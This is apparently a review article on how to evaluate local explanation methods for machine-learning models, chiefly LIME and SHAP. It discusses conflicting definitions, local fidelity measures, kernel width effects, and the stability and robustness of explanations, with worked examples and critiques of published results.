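| Repeat stability: another run gives the same explanation | "identity" (Honegger) | "consistency" (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
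| Conciseness: the explanation uses few features | part of "interpretability" (Ribeiro and colleagues) | "parsimony" (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
| "Consistency" | a feature that adds more in a changed model cannot lose credit (Lundberg and Lee) | another run gives the same explanation (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
| "Efficiency" | the contributions add up (Honegger) | the method is fast and widely usable (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
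| "Missingness" | a feature absent from the input gets zero (Lundberg and Lee) | a feature equal to its baseline gets zero (Sarpong and Commey) |

Such differences in definition can change whether LIME satisfies a property. LIME always satisfies missingness as Lundberg and Lee define it. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) uses the same word for the condition that a feature which never changes the output must get zero weight. LIME can fail this condition when f is not linear, because such a feature may correlate by chance with the surrogate's errors in a random sample of neighbours, and least squares then gives it a small weight.

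### Criteria that conflict

A short explanation cannot in general satisfy the SHAP conditions. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values only if the penalty Ω is zero, which rules out a limit of K features. In the earlier example with features A and B, keeping only A gave a sum of 0.475 instead of the prediction, 0.60. Giving A the whole 0.30 difference between the prediction and the baseline output would correct the sum, but it would overstate A's contribution, which is 0.10 or 0.25 depending on the order in which the features are added.

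An extra line for "all other features" also makes the contributions add up correctly, but the reader cannot see how much each of those features contributes. Suppose a model with 30 features has a baseline output of 0.30 and predicts 0.55, and the five largest contributions total 0.12. The extra line is then 0.13, so more than half of the difference between the baseline and the prediction comes from features that the explanation does not name.

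Shortening the list can break consistency too. Suppose a developer retrains the model that uses features A and B. Its output is still 0.30 with neither feature and 0.40 with only A, but rises to 0.55 with only B and 0.80 with both. A still adds 0.10 without B and 0.25 with B, so its contribution is still 0.175, while B's has risen from 0.125 to 0.325. An explanation limited to one feature would now show B instead of A, so A's weight would drop from 0.175 to zero even though A affects the output as much as before.

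Another conflict arises because a readable weighted sum has no term for an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Take f = x₁ · x₂, where each feature is either 0 or 1, and compare it with two other models:

| Model | Output with both features at 1 | With one at 1 | With neither at 1 | SHAP contributions at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, x₁ · x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
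| Average of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Larger of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), the three models have the same SHAP explanation. If the LIME surrogate gives all four combinations equal weight and has no penalty, its coefficients are also the same for all three models, and only its constant differs. A reader who sees 0.5 for each feature would expect the output to halve if one feature were removed, but the output of the product model falls to zero, and that of the model that returns the larger of the two features does not change.

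A surrogate with a term for x₁ · x₂ would match the product exactly, but ten features form 45 pairs, so the explanation could need 55 weights. If the features vary continuously, a smaller neighbourhood makes a linear surrogate more accurate. When both features are within 0.1 of 1, for example, x₁ + x₂ − 1 is within 0.01 of the product. But LIME describes texts and pictures with on-off features, such as whether a word is present, and these can't be restricted to smaller changes.

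The product model also shows that local accuracy can conflict with local fidelity. LIME's best fit to the four combinations is −0.25 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which misses every output by 0.25, including at the input. SHAP's sum, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, is exact at the input and the baseline but wrong by 0.5 when only one feature is present. Its total squared error is 0.50, against 0.25 for LIME. The results differ because SHAP has to match the model at the input, while LIME minimises its total squared error over the neighbourhood.

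Plausibility and fidelity conflict whenever the model itself has learned something foolish, as the newsgroup classifier had.

### Who decides how much each quality counts?

A list of qualities can help someone design a method even if it has no formulas or weights. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote LIME's objective so that the class of surrogates, the error and the complexity penalty could be changed. They suggested that K, the limit on the number of features in an explanation, could be as large as the user can handle and could differ between inputs. They also proposed showing the user an estimate of how faithful the surrogate is. On this view, a doctor with one minute and an auditor with a week should get different explanations, and a fixed trade-off between error and complexity would serve at least one of them badly.

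Dembinsky and colleagues likewise advise users to choose the qualities that matter for their own goals. When in doubt, they put fidelity first for the sake of trust, and they say parsimony is often the most practical consideration. This advice seems sensible for one person with one task.

It works less well when someone has to compare explanations. Suppose one explanation of a 20-feature model uses three features and has an R² of 0.80, while another uses ten and has an R² of 0.92. The user decides that fidelity should make up 70% of the score and conciseness 30%. If conciseness is the share of features left out, the short explanation scores higher, 0.815 to 0.794. If it is one divided by the number of features used, the long explanation scores higher, 0.674 to 0.660. The ranking changes with the formula for conciseness, even though the user's priorities stay the same.

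Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures come with a threshold for a good score. Where there is none, they recommend comparing the explanation with a naive or random one. This can expose a very bad explanation, but two explanations that both beat a random one may still differ in which qualities they have. Some researchers have combined measures through weighted sums or harmonic means, but there is no consensus on how to combine them.

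The freedom to choose also suits researchers who want to promote a new method. Knab and colleagues observe that researchers often select measures that confirm the improvement they claim. They sort 48 variants of LIME by which of five problems each addresses: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. By their table, 27 of the variants address only one. A narrow aim is reasonable, but improving one quality can make another worse, as when a tighter neighbourhood makes LIME slower. If researchers report only the quality they set out to improve, readers cannot tell whether others got worse. Readers often cannot test this themselves, because about half of the variants had no public code.

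## Why does local fidelity not settle the question?

Local fidelity is the agreement between f and its surrogate g over a neighbourhood. It does not settle which explanation is better, because the score depends on which neighbourhood the researcher picks, and different explanations can score equally well. It is still the obvious candidate for a deciding measure, since LIME already optimises a version of it and a researcher can compute it by running f, without asking anyone what an explanation is for.

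### Four measures of fit

Researchers commonly use four formulas. Here z stands for a neighbour, π for its weight, and f̄ for the weighted average output of f.

| Measure | Formula | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted squared error | Σ π · (f(z) − g(z))² | 0 |
| R² | 1 − Σ π · (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π · (f(z) − f̄)² | 1 |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | square root of the average of (f(z) − g(z))² | 0 |
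| F1 on predicted labels | 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN) | 1 |

The weighted squared error grows with the number of neighbours, so it is of little use for comparing studies. R² avoids this by comparing g with the constant f̄. A score of 0 means g does no better than f̄, and a negative score means it does worse. RMSE is in the same units as f's output, so when f gives a probability, an RMSE of 0.05 means g is typically off by five percentage points.

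F1 checks only whether f and g fall on the same side of the decision threshold, regardless of the size of their outputs. TP counts the neighbours that both put in the positive class, FP those that only g puts there, and FN those that only f puts there. Amparore and colleagues used F1 for local fidelity, a choice that other researchers have disputed. F1 can differ sharply from R². In the earlier example with three neighbours, R² was 0.96, but g approved two of the loans and f approved only one, so F1 was 0.67.

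Each of these formulas needs a set of neighbours, and researchers have no standard way to choose it. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) objects that LIME's default kernel width is too large for the neighbourhood to count as local. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) rescales each feature to a standard deviation of 1, then keeps every neighbour within 0.2 of x.

### Equal scores, different slopes

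A model with one feature is enough to show why the choice matters. Let f(z) = z³, and fit a line by least squares around z = 0, using neighbours spread evenly from −h to h. The line passes through the origin by symmetry. Its slope is the average of z · z³ divided by the average of z²:

slope = (h⁴/5) / (h²/3) = 3h²/5

This gives 0.6 for h = 1 and 2.4 for h = 2, while the derivative of f at 0 is zero. R² is the variance of the line divided by the variance of f:

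R² = (3h²/5)² · (h²/3) / (h⁶/7) = 63/75 = 0.84

The h cancels, so R² is 0.84 for every neighbourhood. Local concordance can't separate the lines either, because they all agree with f at 0. The differences appear only when a line meets a neighbourhood other than its own:

| Slope of the line | R² from −1 to 1 | R² from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the derivative) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| 2.4 | −6.72 | 0.84 |

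The line with slope 0 correctly describes how f responds to a tiny change, yet it scores zero in both columns.

The other measures do not single out a slope. RMSE is 0.15·h³, so a researcher could make it as small as they like by shrinking the neighbourhood. With a decision threshold of 0.5, F1 is 0.89 for h = 1 and 0.80 for h = 2. Below h = 0.79 it is undefined, because neither f nor g reaches the threshold anywhere in the neighbourhood. R² also depends on the shape of the neighbourhood. If the neighbours follow a normal distribution around 0 instead of being spread evenly, R² is 0.60 for every width.

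### How the kernel width can hide a feature

LIME's kernel width controls how far the neighbourhood effectively reaches, much as h does here. Garreau and von Luxburg worked out what it does to the weights when f is linear and LIME sorts each feature into bins. If feature j has slope aⱼ, its average weight is

βⱼ = −aⱼ · θⱼ / [ αⱼ · (1 − αⱼ) ]

Here αⱼ is the share of the neighbours' total weight that falls in the same bin as x, and θⱼ depends on where the weighted neighbours lie relative to the two edges of that bin. The formula simplifies to the slope times the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the bin and its weighted average outside. When the two averages are equal, the feature's weight is zero, however steep the slope. This happens when the weighted neighbours are centred on the middle of the bin, and changing the kernel width moves their centre.

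For example, let f(x) = x for a feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At x = 0.5, the bin runs from 0 to 0.67. With Garreau and von Luxburg's kernel, exp(−D²/2ν²), a width ν of 0.5 gives the feature a weight of −0.11, and a width of 1 gives it a weight of 0.13. At a width of about 0.69, the weight is zero, even though f depends only on this feature.

Garreau and von Luxburg showed the effect with f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and eight irrelevant features. At a width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1, although f depends equally strongly on both. At a width of 0.53, x₂ dropped out while x₁ kept a non-zero weight. They concluded that users should not take the size of the weights too seriously, and they knew of no well-founded rule for choosing the width.

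Their version of LIME has no penalty and measures distance from the raw feature values. The reference code's default distance only counts the bins that a neighbour does not share with x. For a given feature, it therefore treats all neighbours within a bin the same, so the kernel width does not change the average inside the bin or the average outside it. If f is linear, the width cancels out, and a user of the default settings cannot make a feature vanish by changing the width. The width does matter if f contains interactions, or if the user turns the bins off and f is curved, as in the cubic example.

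### Where should the neighbourhood be centred?

LIME gives the most weight to copies close to x. Shrestha and colleagues describe an alternative from Laugel and colleagues' *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018), which samples around the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to the other. One reason to do this, given by Khadka and colleagues, is that if x is far from the boundary, all its neighbours may belong to one class, and a surrogate can classify them all correctly even if its own boundary runs in the wrong direction.

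For the earlier loan applicant, a surrogate fitted to incomes between 60,000 and 80,000 matches f perfectly and gives income a weight of zero. But the bank would refuse her if her income fell to 38,000, and a surrogate fitted around that point also matches f perfectly while giving income a weight of 0.1 per 10,000. The first surrogate describes the effect of small changes to her situation, and the second describes what could lead the bank to refuse her.

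### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, turned this dependence into a general theory. They showed that eight popular methods all approximate f with a linear function and differ in two choices, the neighbourhood and the loss, which is the quantity that the fit minimises:

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the fit compares |
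|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a variant without on-off features | x plus normally distributed noise | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus normally distributed noise | slopes |
| Vanilla Gradients | x plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | points on the line from zero to x | slopes |
| Gradient × Input | points on that line very close to x | slopes |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, weighted by distance | outputs |
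| KernelSHAP | the same, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | x altered one feature at a time | outputs |

Their "no free lunch" theorem rules out an explanation that is best everywhere. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that a surrogate of the permitted type can have over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d. Otherwise its error would be below d everywhere, and d would not be the smallest possible worst-case error. For example, if f(z) = z³ and inputs range from −2 to 2, the best line has a slope of 3 and misses f by 2 at four points, so every line misses by at least 2 somewhere.

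The theorem is weaker than its name may suggest. Its proof builds the bad neighbourhood around a point chosen because the explanation fails there, and users may not care about that point. If f is linear, d is zero and the theorem no longer implies any error. Han and colleagues also hold that the best explanation is well defined once the neighbourhood and the loss are specified. Fidelity therefore remains a valid measure under their result, and the disagreement becomes one about which neighbourhood to choose.

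To help with that choice, they propose a minimum requirement that if f is itself linear, the explanation should recover it. They trained a linear regression with 20 features on World Health Organization life expectancy data and explained 100 of its predictions. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP and three other methods recovered each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Someone who wants slopes therefore has a reason to prefer the first two methods, but someone who wants to know how much each feature added to the prediction, compared with a feature value of zero, would want the product.

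Han and colleagues then altered the features that each explanation ranked as least important and measured how much a neural network's output changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and the other methods that compare x with zero did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best. How a researcher alters the inputs can therefore determine which method does best.

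### Scoring LIME on what it minimises

LIME's reference code computes R² on the same neighbours it used to fit the surrogate. Han and colleagues knew of no implementation of LIME that holds out neighbours for testing, so a surrogate can fit noise in its sample. How much this inflates the score depends on the number of neighbours. If the outputs of f were pure noise, a regression on ten features would still have an average R² of about 0.20 with 50 equally weighted neighbours, Captum's default number, but only 0.002 with 5,000. Scoring the surrogate on new neighbours avoids this inflation with little extra computation, though with LIME's usual sample size it should rarely change the result by much.

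Measuring local fidelity on new neighbours does not make it a fair way to compare methods. Without a penalty or a limit on features, LIME's surrogate has the lowest weighted squared error of any linear function on the neighbours it was fitted to. Scoring SHAP by the same error in the same neighbourhood can only show that SHAP was designed for something else, as in the earlier example of a model that multiplies two features.

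Still, it is normal to judge a method by the quantity it minimises. Few people consider it circular to judge a regression model by its squared error on new data. A poor local fidelity score for LIME is also convincing because LIME fits its explanations to maximise local fidelity.

### Neighbours that do not resemble real inputs

Because LIME draws the values for each column of a table separately, it may run a credit model on a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model's behavior on inputs unlike its data can make an explanation misleading about the inputs that actually occur.

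Several variants of LIME try to produce more realistic neighbours. Khadka and colleagues describe CALIME, which infers causal relationships between the features from a reference data set and preserves them when it alters x. In their experiments, CALIME had a higher average fidelity than LIME, with an R² of 0.61 against 0.50, but it took 52 to 65 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.1 to 0.2. AutoLIME alters a compressed representation of x that a neural network has learned from the training data. Both variants need data that a person who can only query the model may not have.

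Testing fidelity only on realistic neighbours can hide a wrong explanation. Suppose that f(x) = x₁, and that x₂ equals x₁ in every realistic input. The surrogates x₁, x₂ and 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ all have an R² of 1 on these inputs, even though the second gives all its weight to a feature that f ignores. A fidelity test can detect this mistake only if it includes unrealistic inputs where the two features differ. So an evaluator has to choose between testing the model on the kind of inputs it will be used on and being able to tell related features apart.

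### What a weighted sum leaves out

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, argue that additive methods such as LIME and SHAP are unreliable when features interact. They trained a random forest on records of the Titanic's passengers, and it predicted a 96% chance of survival for a two-year-old boy in second class. They explained this prediction with Break Down, a method that fixes the features one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. With class fixed first, second class lowered his predicted chance by 7 percentage points and his age then raised it by 81. With age fixed first, his age raised it by 27 points and second class raised it by another 48. Age and class together add about 75 points in either order, but the sign for class depends on whether it is fixed before or after age.

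They also report that LIME and SHAP gave opposite signs for age, sex and class, but this part of the evidence is doubtful. According to their figures, LIME showed being male as strongly increasing the predicted chance of survival, which is hard to believe of a model trained on Titanic data. Reversing LIME's signs would make all three agree with SHAP's, so the LIME weights may refer to the probability of dying. The two Break Down orders conflict whichever probability the LIME weights refer to.

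To find out how common the problem is, Gosiewska and Biecek searched for interactions in 5,600 explanations of four models on each of 28 data sets. They state that about 71% of the explanations contained interactions, but the counts in their tables add up to 2,036, or 36%. Of these, 205 came from a model that cannot have interactions because each of its decision trees uses only one feature. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute these false detections to correlations in the data. Among the other three models, the share is 44%. That is still high enough to worry someone who relies on weighted sums, but it includes an unknown number of similar false detections.

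A user can learn from a fidelity score that an explanation leaves something out, but not what it leaves out. Of the three earlier models with identical LIME weights, R² is 1 for the average of the two features and 0.67 for both the product and the larger value. The user can therefore distinguish the average from the other two models by R², but cannot distinguish the product from the larger value.

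### What recent variants gain

Developers have responded to LIME's low fidelity by changing where it samples, what kind of surrogate it fits, or both. Shrestha and colleagues call their method HF-LIME, and Khadka and colleagues call theirs ABLE. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, introduced NDT-LIME. All three claim higher fidelity, but they do not measure the same thing:

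| | HF-LIME | ABLE | NDT-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | sum of bent lines and their products | logistic regression | decision tree with softened splits |
| Fidelity | RMSE on 50,000 generated neighbours | R² on neighbours not used for the fit | R² on altered copies of x |
| Reported result | 64.8% lower than LIME on average | 0.906 on average, against 0.502 for LIME | higher than LIME on seven of eight data sets |

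HF-LIME draws its neighbours from a ball around x, whereas LIME samples widely and gives distant neighbours less weight. An earlier method, LEMON, samples the same way as HF-LIME but keeps a linear surrogate. LEMON's RMSE was 47% below LIME's, and HF-LIME's change of surrogate reduced the remaining error by 32%, so most of the total gain came from sampling. Shrestha and colleagues state that HF-LIME had the lowest error throughout, but LEMON's was lower in two of their 90 comparisons.

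Some of LIME's scores in that study are suspiciously bad. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, LIME's RMSE at the default width was 0.985. The network's outputs are probabilities, so a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an RMSE of at most 0.5. A least-squares fit to neighbours like the test ones could not have done worse than that constant. LIME's surrogate was probably tested far from the points that determined its fit, in which case the score reflects the mismatch between neighbourhoods more than the limits of a linear model.

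ABLE starts from copies of x within the 0.2 radius. It uses an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that alters the model's decision, to push each copy across the decision boundary, and then a second attack to bring it back. It fits a logistic regression to the resulting pairs. Khadka and colleagues tested it on 18 models, and one of its four versions had the highest fidelity for 16 of them. However, they scored each method on neighbours drawn by that method's own procedure. They therefore tested ABLE close to x and LIME over a much wider area, so ABLE's average of 0.906 and LIME's of 0.502 do not come from the same test.

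Results for the same method also vary between studies. GLIME, another variant with a linear surrogate, had exactly the same average fidelity as LIME in Khadka and colleagues' experiments, but beat LIME on all eight data sets in Bouyahia and Kalogeratos' experiments. The two studies used different models and neighbourhoods, and there is no agreed reference for deciding which result is typical.

### Does a more flexible surrogate always fit better?

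A more flexible surrogate is guaranteed to have a lower error only if it can reproduce every surrogate of the simpler type, the fitting procedure finds the true minimum, and the score uses the same loss and neighbours as the fit. The cubic example meets these conditions if the surrogate may include a z³ term. R² then rises from 0.84 to 1, but the "explanation" is f itself.

HF-LIME meets the first condition if its limit on the number of terms is high enough, because two bent lines can combine into a straight one. But its improvement over LEMON was not guaranteed, because it builds the surrogate step by step and may miss the best combination, and because overfitting can show up on the generated test neighbours.

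A decision tree does not meet the first condition, because it needs many steps to approximate a slope. Splitting each of ten features once takes 1,024 leaves, and if f is a plain sum of evenly spread features, the tree's R² is still only 0.75. This may explain why NDT-LIME did worse than the linear surrogate on only one dataset, the Ames housing data, which have 80 features. Its R² there was 0.713, compared with 0.865 for the linear surrogate. On the California housing data, which have eight features, NDT-LIME's R² was 0.960 and the linear surrogate's was 0.297. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos do not mention testing on separate neighbours, so part of NDT-LIME's gain could come from overfitting, although a gap as wide as the one on the California data probably reflects real curvature in the model.

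With surrogates like these, a high score may also describe a function the reader never sees. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the bent lines that involve a feature into one number, which it shows to the reader. For example, f(z) = |z| is the sum of two bent lines, one rising to the right of zero and one rising to the left, each with a coefficient of 1. The surrogate can match f perfectly, but adding the coefficients gives the feature a weight of 2, while the slope of f is 1 on one side and −1 on the other. RMSE is zero in this case because it measures the error of the surrogate, not of the weight shown to the reader.

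### What a high score establishes

Fidelity narrows down the weights once the neighbourhood is fixed, if the features vary independently and the surrogate is linear. In the cubic example with h = 1, raising the slope from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers R² from 0.84 to 0.82, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 0.47. With several independent features, changing a weight from its best value raises the average squared error by the square of the change times the variance of that feature, so a very different list of weights cannot fit nearly as well.

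A high score on new neighbours also supports predictions about f within the neighbourhood, although the average error can hide larger ones. The line with slope 0.6 typically misses z³ by 0.15 between −1 and 1, but by 0.40 at the ends. A low R² from a fit with all the features, no penalty and plenty of neighbours shows that no other weighted sum of those features would follow f closely in the neighbourhood, so a different linear method will not help.

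*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local explanation of a complex model, taken alone, gives the reader no tangible information about the model. It becomes informative only if the reader is also told that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. A fidelity score partly provides this context if it comes with a description of the neighbourhood, because the reader then knows where the weights apply and how large the errors are. For the loan applicant, the R² of 1 supports the claim that income has no effect on her score between 60,000 and 80,000, but not the broader claim that the bank ignores income.

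## Should a good explanation be stable?

LIME can produce different weights when run twice on the same loan application. Because the model and the input are the same, the difference can only come from LIME's random sample. Repeat stability measures how similar the explanations are across several runs on one input. LIME can also produce different weights for two almost identical applicants, but the model may respond differently to each applicant, so different explanations may be correct. Input robustness measures how similar the explanations are for slightly different inputs.

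Researchers often use one name for both stability across repeated runs and stability across similar inputs. Knab and colleagues use "stability issue" to cover small changes to the input, random sampling, repeated runs and even changes to the model. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) uses "robustness" for stability across repeated runs, which Amparore and colleagues call "reiteration similarity". Bouyahia and Kalogeratos distinguish the two. They define "stability" as the average cosine similarity between the weights from repeated runs, and "regularity" as the average between the weights for an input and those for its nearest neighbours in the data.

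### Why two runs on one input differ

If f is linear and LIME uses the raw features without a penalty, every run gives the same weights, because the surrogate fits any sample of neighbours exactly. The weights vary between runs only when f is nonlinear. In the earlier example, where f(z) = z³ and the neighbours range from −1 to 1, the slope is about 0.6. Its standard deviation between runs is about 0.046 with 50 neighbours and 0.0046 with 5,000, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neighbours.

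The effect of the kernel width depends on the number of features, d. Narrowing the neighbourhood to a fraction h of its width leaves only about h^d of the neighbours with any real weight. If f curves smoothly, the surrogate's errors shrink to about h² of their former size, and the spread of each feature shrinks to h. With n neighbours drawn, the standard deviation of a weight is then roughly proportional to

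h^(1 − d/2) / √n

Halving the width reduces the variation by about 30% with one feature but multiplies it by 16 with ten features. Offsetting that increase would take 256 times as many neighbours.

LIME's ridge penalty can make matters worse when the kernel is narrow, because most neighbours then have tiny weights and the penalty dominates the fit. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) argue in *OptiLIME* that LIME does not need the penalty, because ridge regression helps with noisy data and the outputs of f contain no noise.

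### Two indices and a trade-off

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposed running LIME several times on one input and comparing every pair of runs. Its Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If each run selects seven features and two runs share five, that pair scores 5/7. Its Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the features' weights, using a 95% confidence interval around each weight in each run. A feature's score is the share of pairs whose intervals for that feature overlap, and CSI is the average of these scores.

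"Statistical Stability Indices for LIME" proposes indices that measure how consistent LIME's explanations are across repeated runs. It tests them on a model trained on Italian loan applications, with ten runs of LIME per setting. One choice of kernel width and penalty gave high scores, while a bad choice gave the same applicant a different explanation on each run. The paper warns that consistent explanations may still be a poor match for the model.

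CSI measures how often the confidence intervals from repeated LIME runs overlap, not how far apart the feature weights are. If the intervals are accurate and the runs have the same expected feature weights, two 95% intervals for the same feature overlap about 99.4% of the time, whether LIME draws 50 neighbours or 5,000. With 50, the feature weights vary ten times as much, but the intervals are also ten times as wide. With a narrow kernel, the intervals are too narrow because the formula divides the weighted squared error by the number of neighbours drawn, including those with almost no weight. If only 200 of 5,000 neighbours count, the intervals are five times too narrow and overlap about 42% of the time.

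*OptiLIME* reports a trade-off between stability and fidelity. When Visani and colleagues used LIME to explain a polynomial with one feature, widening the kernel raised CSI, their index of stability, and lowered R², their measure of fidelity. Their method therefore lets the user set a target for R², such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that meets it. The trade-off is plausible with many features, but with one feature some of the rise in CSI may come from how the index computes its intervals. R² also doesn't always fall as the kernel widens. For z³, it was 0.84 at every width.

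### How many neighbours are enough?

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, used a statistical test to choose the sample size. The Lasso adds features one at a time, each time picking the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would still beat the runner-up in a new sample. If the p-value, p, is above the chosen level α, it starts again with a larger sample of

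n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. With 1,000 neighbours, α = 0.05 and p = 0.20, the new sample has about 3,820.

Zhou and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the same input and compared the lists of top features by their Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either:

| Explained prediction | Top 1: LIME | Top 1: S-LIME | Top 5: LIME | Top 5: S-LIME |
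|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, breast cancer | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, patient 1 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Recurrent network, sepsis, patient 2 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

An index of 0.26 means that two lists of five shared about two features. LIME used 1,000 neighbours, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the random forest and 100,000 for the network, so much of the gain may come from the larger samples. S-LIME does, however, spare the user from guessing the sample size.

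If two features matter equally, no sample is large enough to settle which ranks higher, so Zhou and colleagues set a maximum sample size. One of their test functions has a slope of 5.2 for one feature and 5 for another, and LIME's top-four lists had a Jaccard index of 0.79. Swapping two such features hardly changes the surrogate's accuracy, but a reader who sees only one of them may wrongly conclude that the other doesn't matter.

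### GLIME and the danger of a perfect score

In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated that when LIME divides a picture into 20 patches and uses a kernel width of 0.25, a copy with half its patches missing gets a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The regularization penalty then affects the explanation more than the samples do. Even with more than 2,000 samples, LIME's lists of the top 20 patches from different runs had a Jaccard index of about 0.4. Two random lists would score about 0.33 for a picture with 40 patches.

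Tan and colleagues' alternative, GLIME-Binomial, builds the kernel into the sampling. It keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)) and weights all copies equally. With enough samples, it gives the same explanation as LIME. Tan and colleagues report that 200 to 400 samples were enough for stable results.

The comparison at a width of 0.25 is doubtful. This is LIME's documented default for cosine distance, but Tan and colleagues' formula counts missing patches. Under cosine distance, a copy with half its patches missing has a weight of 0.25 by the 2016 paper's formula, or 0.50 with the reference code's square root, and the penalty no longer dominates. At the same width, GLIME-Binomial's formula removes each patch with a probability of one in nine million, so a sample of 400 copies would almost always be 400 unaltered pictures. A fit to these identical pictures would return the same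 result every time but could not rank the patches. This objection does not apply at larger widths, where Tan and colleagues still found that GLIME-Binomial needed fewer samples than LIME.

They also proved that LIME converges if the sample size grows in proportion to 2^(8d), among other factors, while their bound for GLIME-Binomial has no such term. But LIME may need fewer samples than this, because the bound only shows how many are enough. For LIME without the penalty, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) gives a bound that grows with d⁷ instead.

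Fixing the random seed produces the same explanation on every run, with no extra samples. All deterministic methods score 1 on the robustness measure in *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models*. However, a fixed seed only hides the variation, because someone using another seed would still get different weights.

### Measuring robustness to small changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the best-known measure of input robustness. They argued that an explanation should stay roughly constant near the input if people are to use it there in place of the model. If e(x) is the list of weights for x, their measure is the largest change in the weights relative to the change in the input:

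L(x) = max of ‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖ / ‖x − x̃‖, over all x̃ within ε of x

A low value of L means high robustness. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set ε to 0.1 and searched for the worst x̃, or compared pairs from the test data if the features were categorical. LIME and SHAP explained a linear classifier stably, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between nearby points. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, small changes affected every method they tried, and LIME was affected the most. They thought no value of L was ideal in general and used it only to compare methods. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025).

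With LIME, L also includes sampling noise. For z³ at z = 0, L is at most 0.3 without this noise. But with 5,000 neighbours, two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.0065, so comparing inputs 0.001 apart would give a ratio of about 6.5 from noise alone. An evaluator has to hold the sample fixed, or average many runs, before using L to measure input robustness.

The measure also depends on what the weights mean. For the earlier model 2x₁ + 3x₂, both explanations are correct, but L is 0 for LIME without bins or a penalty and 3 for SHAP, because only SHAP's numbers change with the input. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) found that LIME was the least robust of three methods, but that its weights were the closest to the known ones on two similarity measures.

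### When the correct weights change sharply

Like Honegger's axioms, these measures do not test whether an explanation depends on the model. An explainer that returned the same weights for every input would get a perfect score on all of them.

A faithful explanation can also rate very poorly on stability. In the earlier loan model, the score stops rising at an income of 50,000, so the correct slopes for incomes of 49,900 and 50,100 are 0.1 and 0 per 10,000. With income in units of 10,000, the applicants are 0.02 apart, so the ratio of the difference in slope to the difference in income is 5, and it grows without limit as both incomes approach 50,000. Surrogates fitted to incomes within 10,000 of each applicant would reduce the ratio to 0.075, but they would give both applicants a slope of about 0.05, which is wrong for both if the question is how a small raise would affect the score.

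The same thing happens at a decision boundary. Suppose the bank's model returned only 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, with the boundary at an income of 38,000. The best linear surrogate for incomes within 1,000 of the applicant's would give income a weight of 0.75 per 1,000 for an applicant at the boundary and zero for anyone more than 1,000 from it.

Mathematical results also link the robustness of explanations to the smoothness of the model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that locally smooth models lead to robust explanations for several explainers, including SHAP. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a limit on how fast the weights can change in C-LIME and SmoothGrad. This limit rises with the model's steepest slope and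 falls as the neighbourhood widens.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves asked whether explanations should be robust when the model is not. They thought a developer debugging a model may need to see its erratic behaviour, while someone who wants to understand the underlying phenomenon needs an explanation that excludes that behaviour. The second purpose seems to require more than a description of f, since the explainer would have to omit some of what the model does.

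### Separating the explainer from the model

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness* (December 2025) that the usual measures penalize the explainer for weaknesses of the model. Two pictures may look alike to a person while the network responds to them differently. When the researchers added random noise of up to 0.05 to a picture, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. If the explanations change as well, the explainer may only be reflecting the change in the network's response.

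They therefore count inputs as similar only if the model's outputs are also close. Let F be the network's raw score for the predicted class. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is

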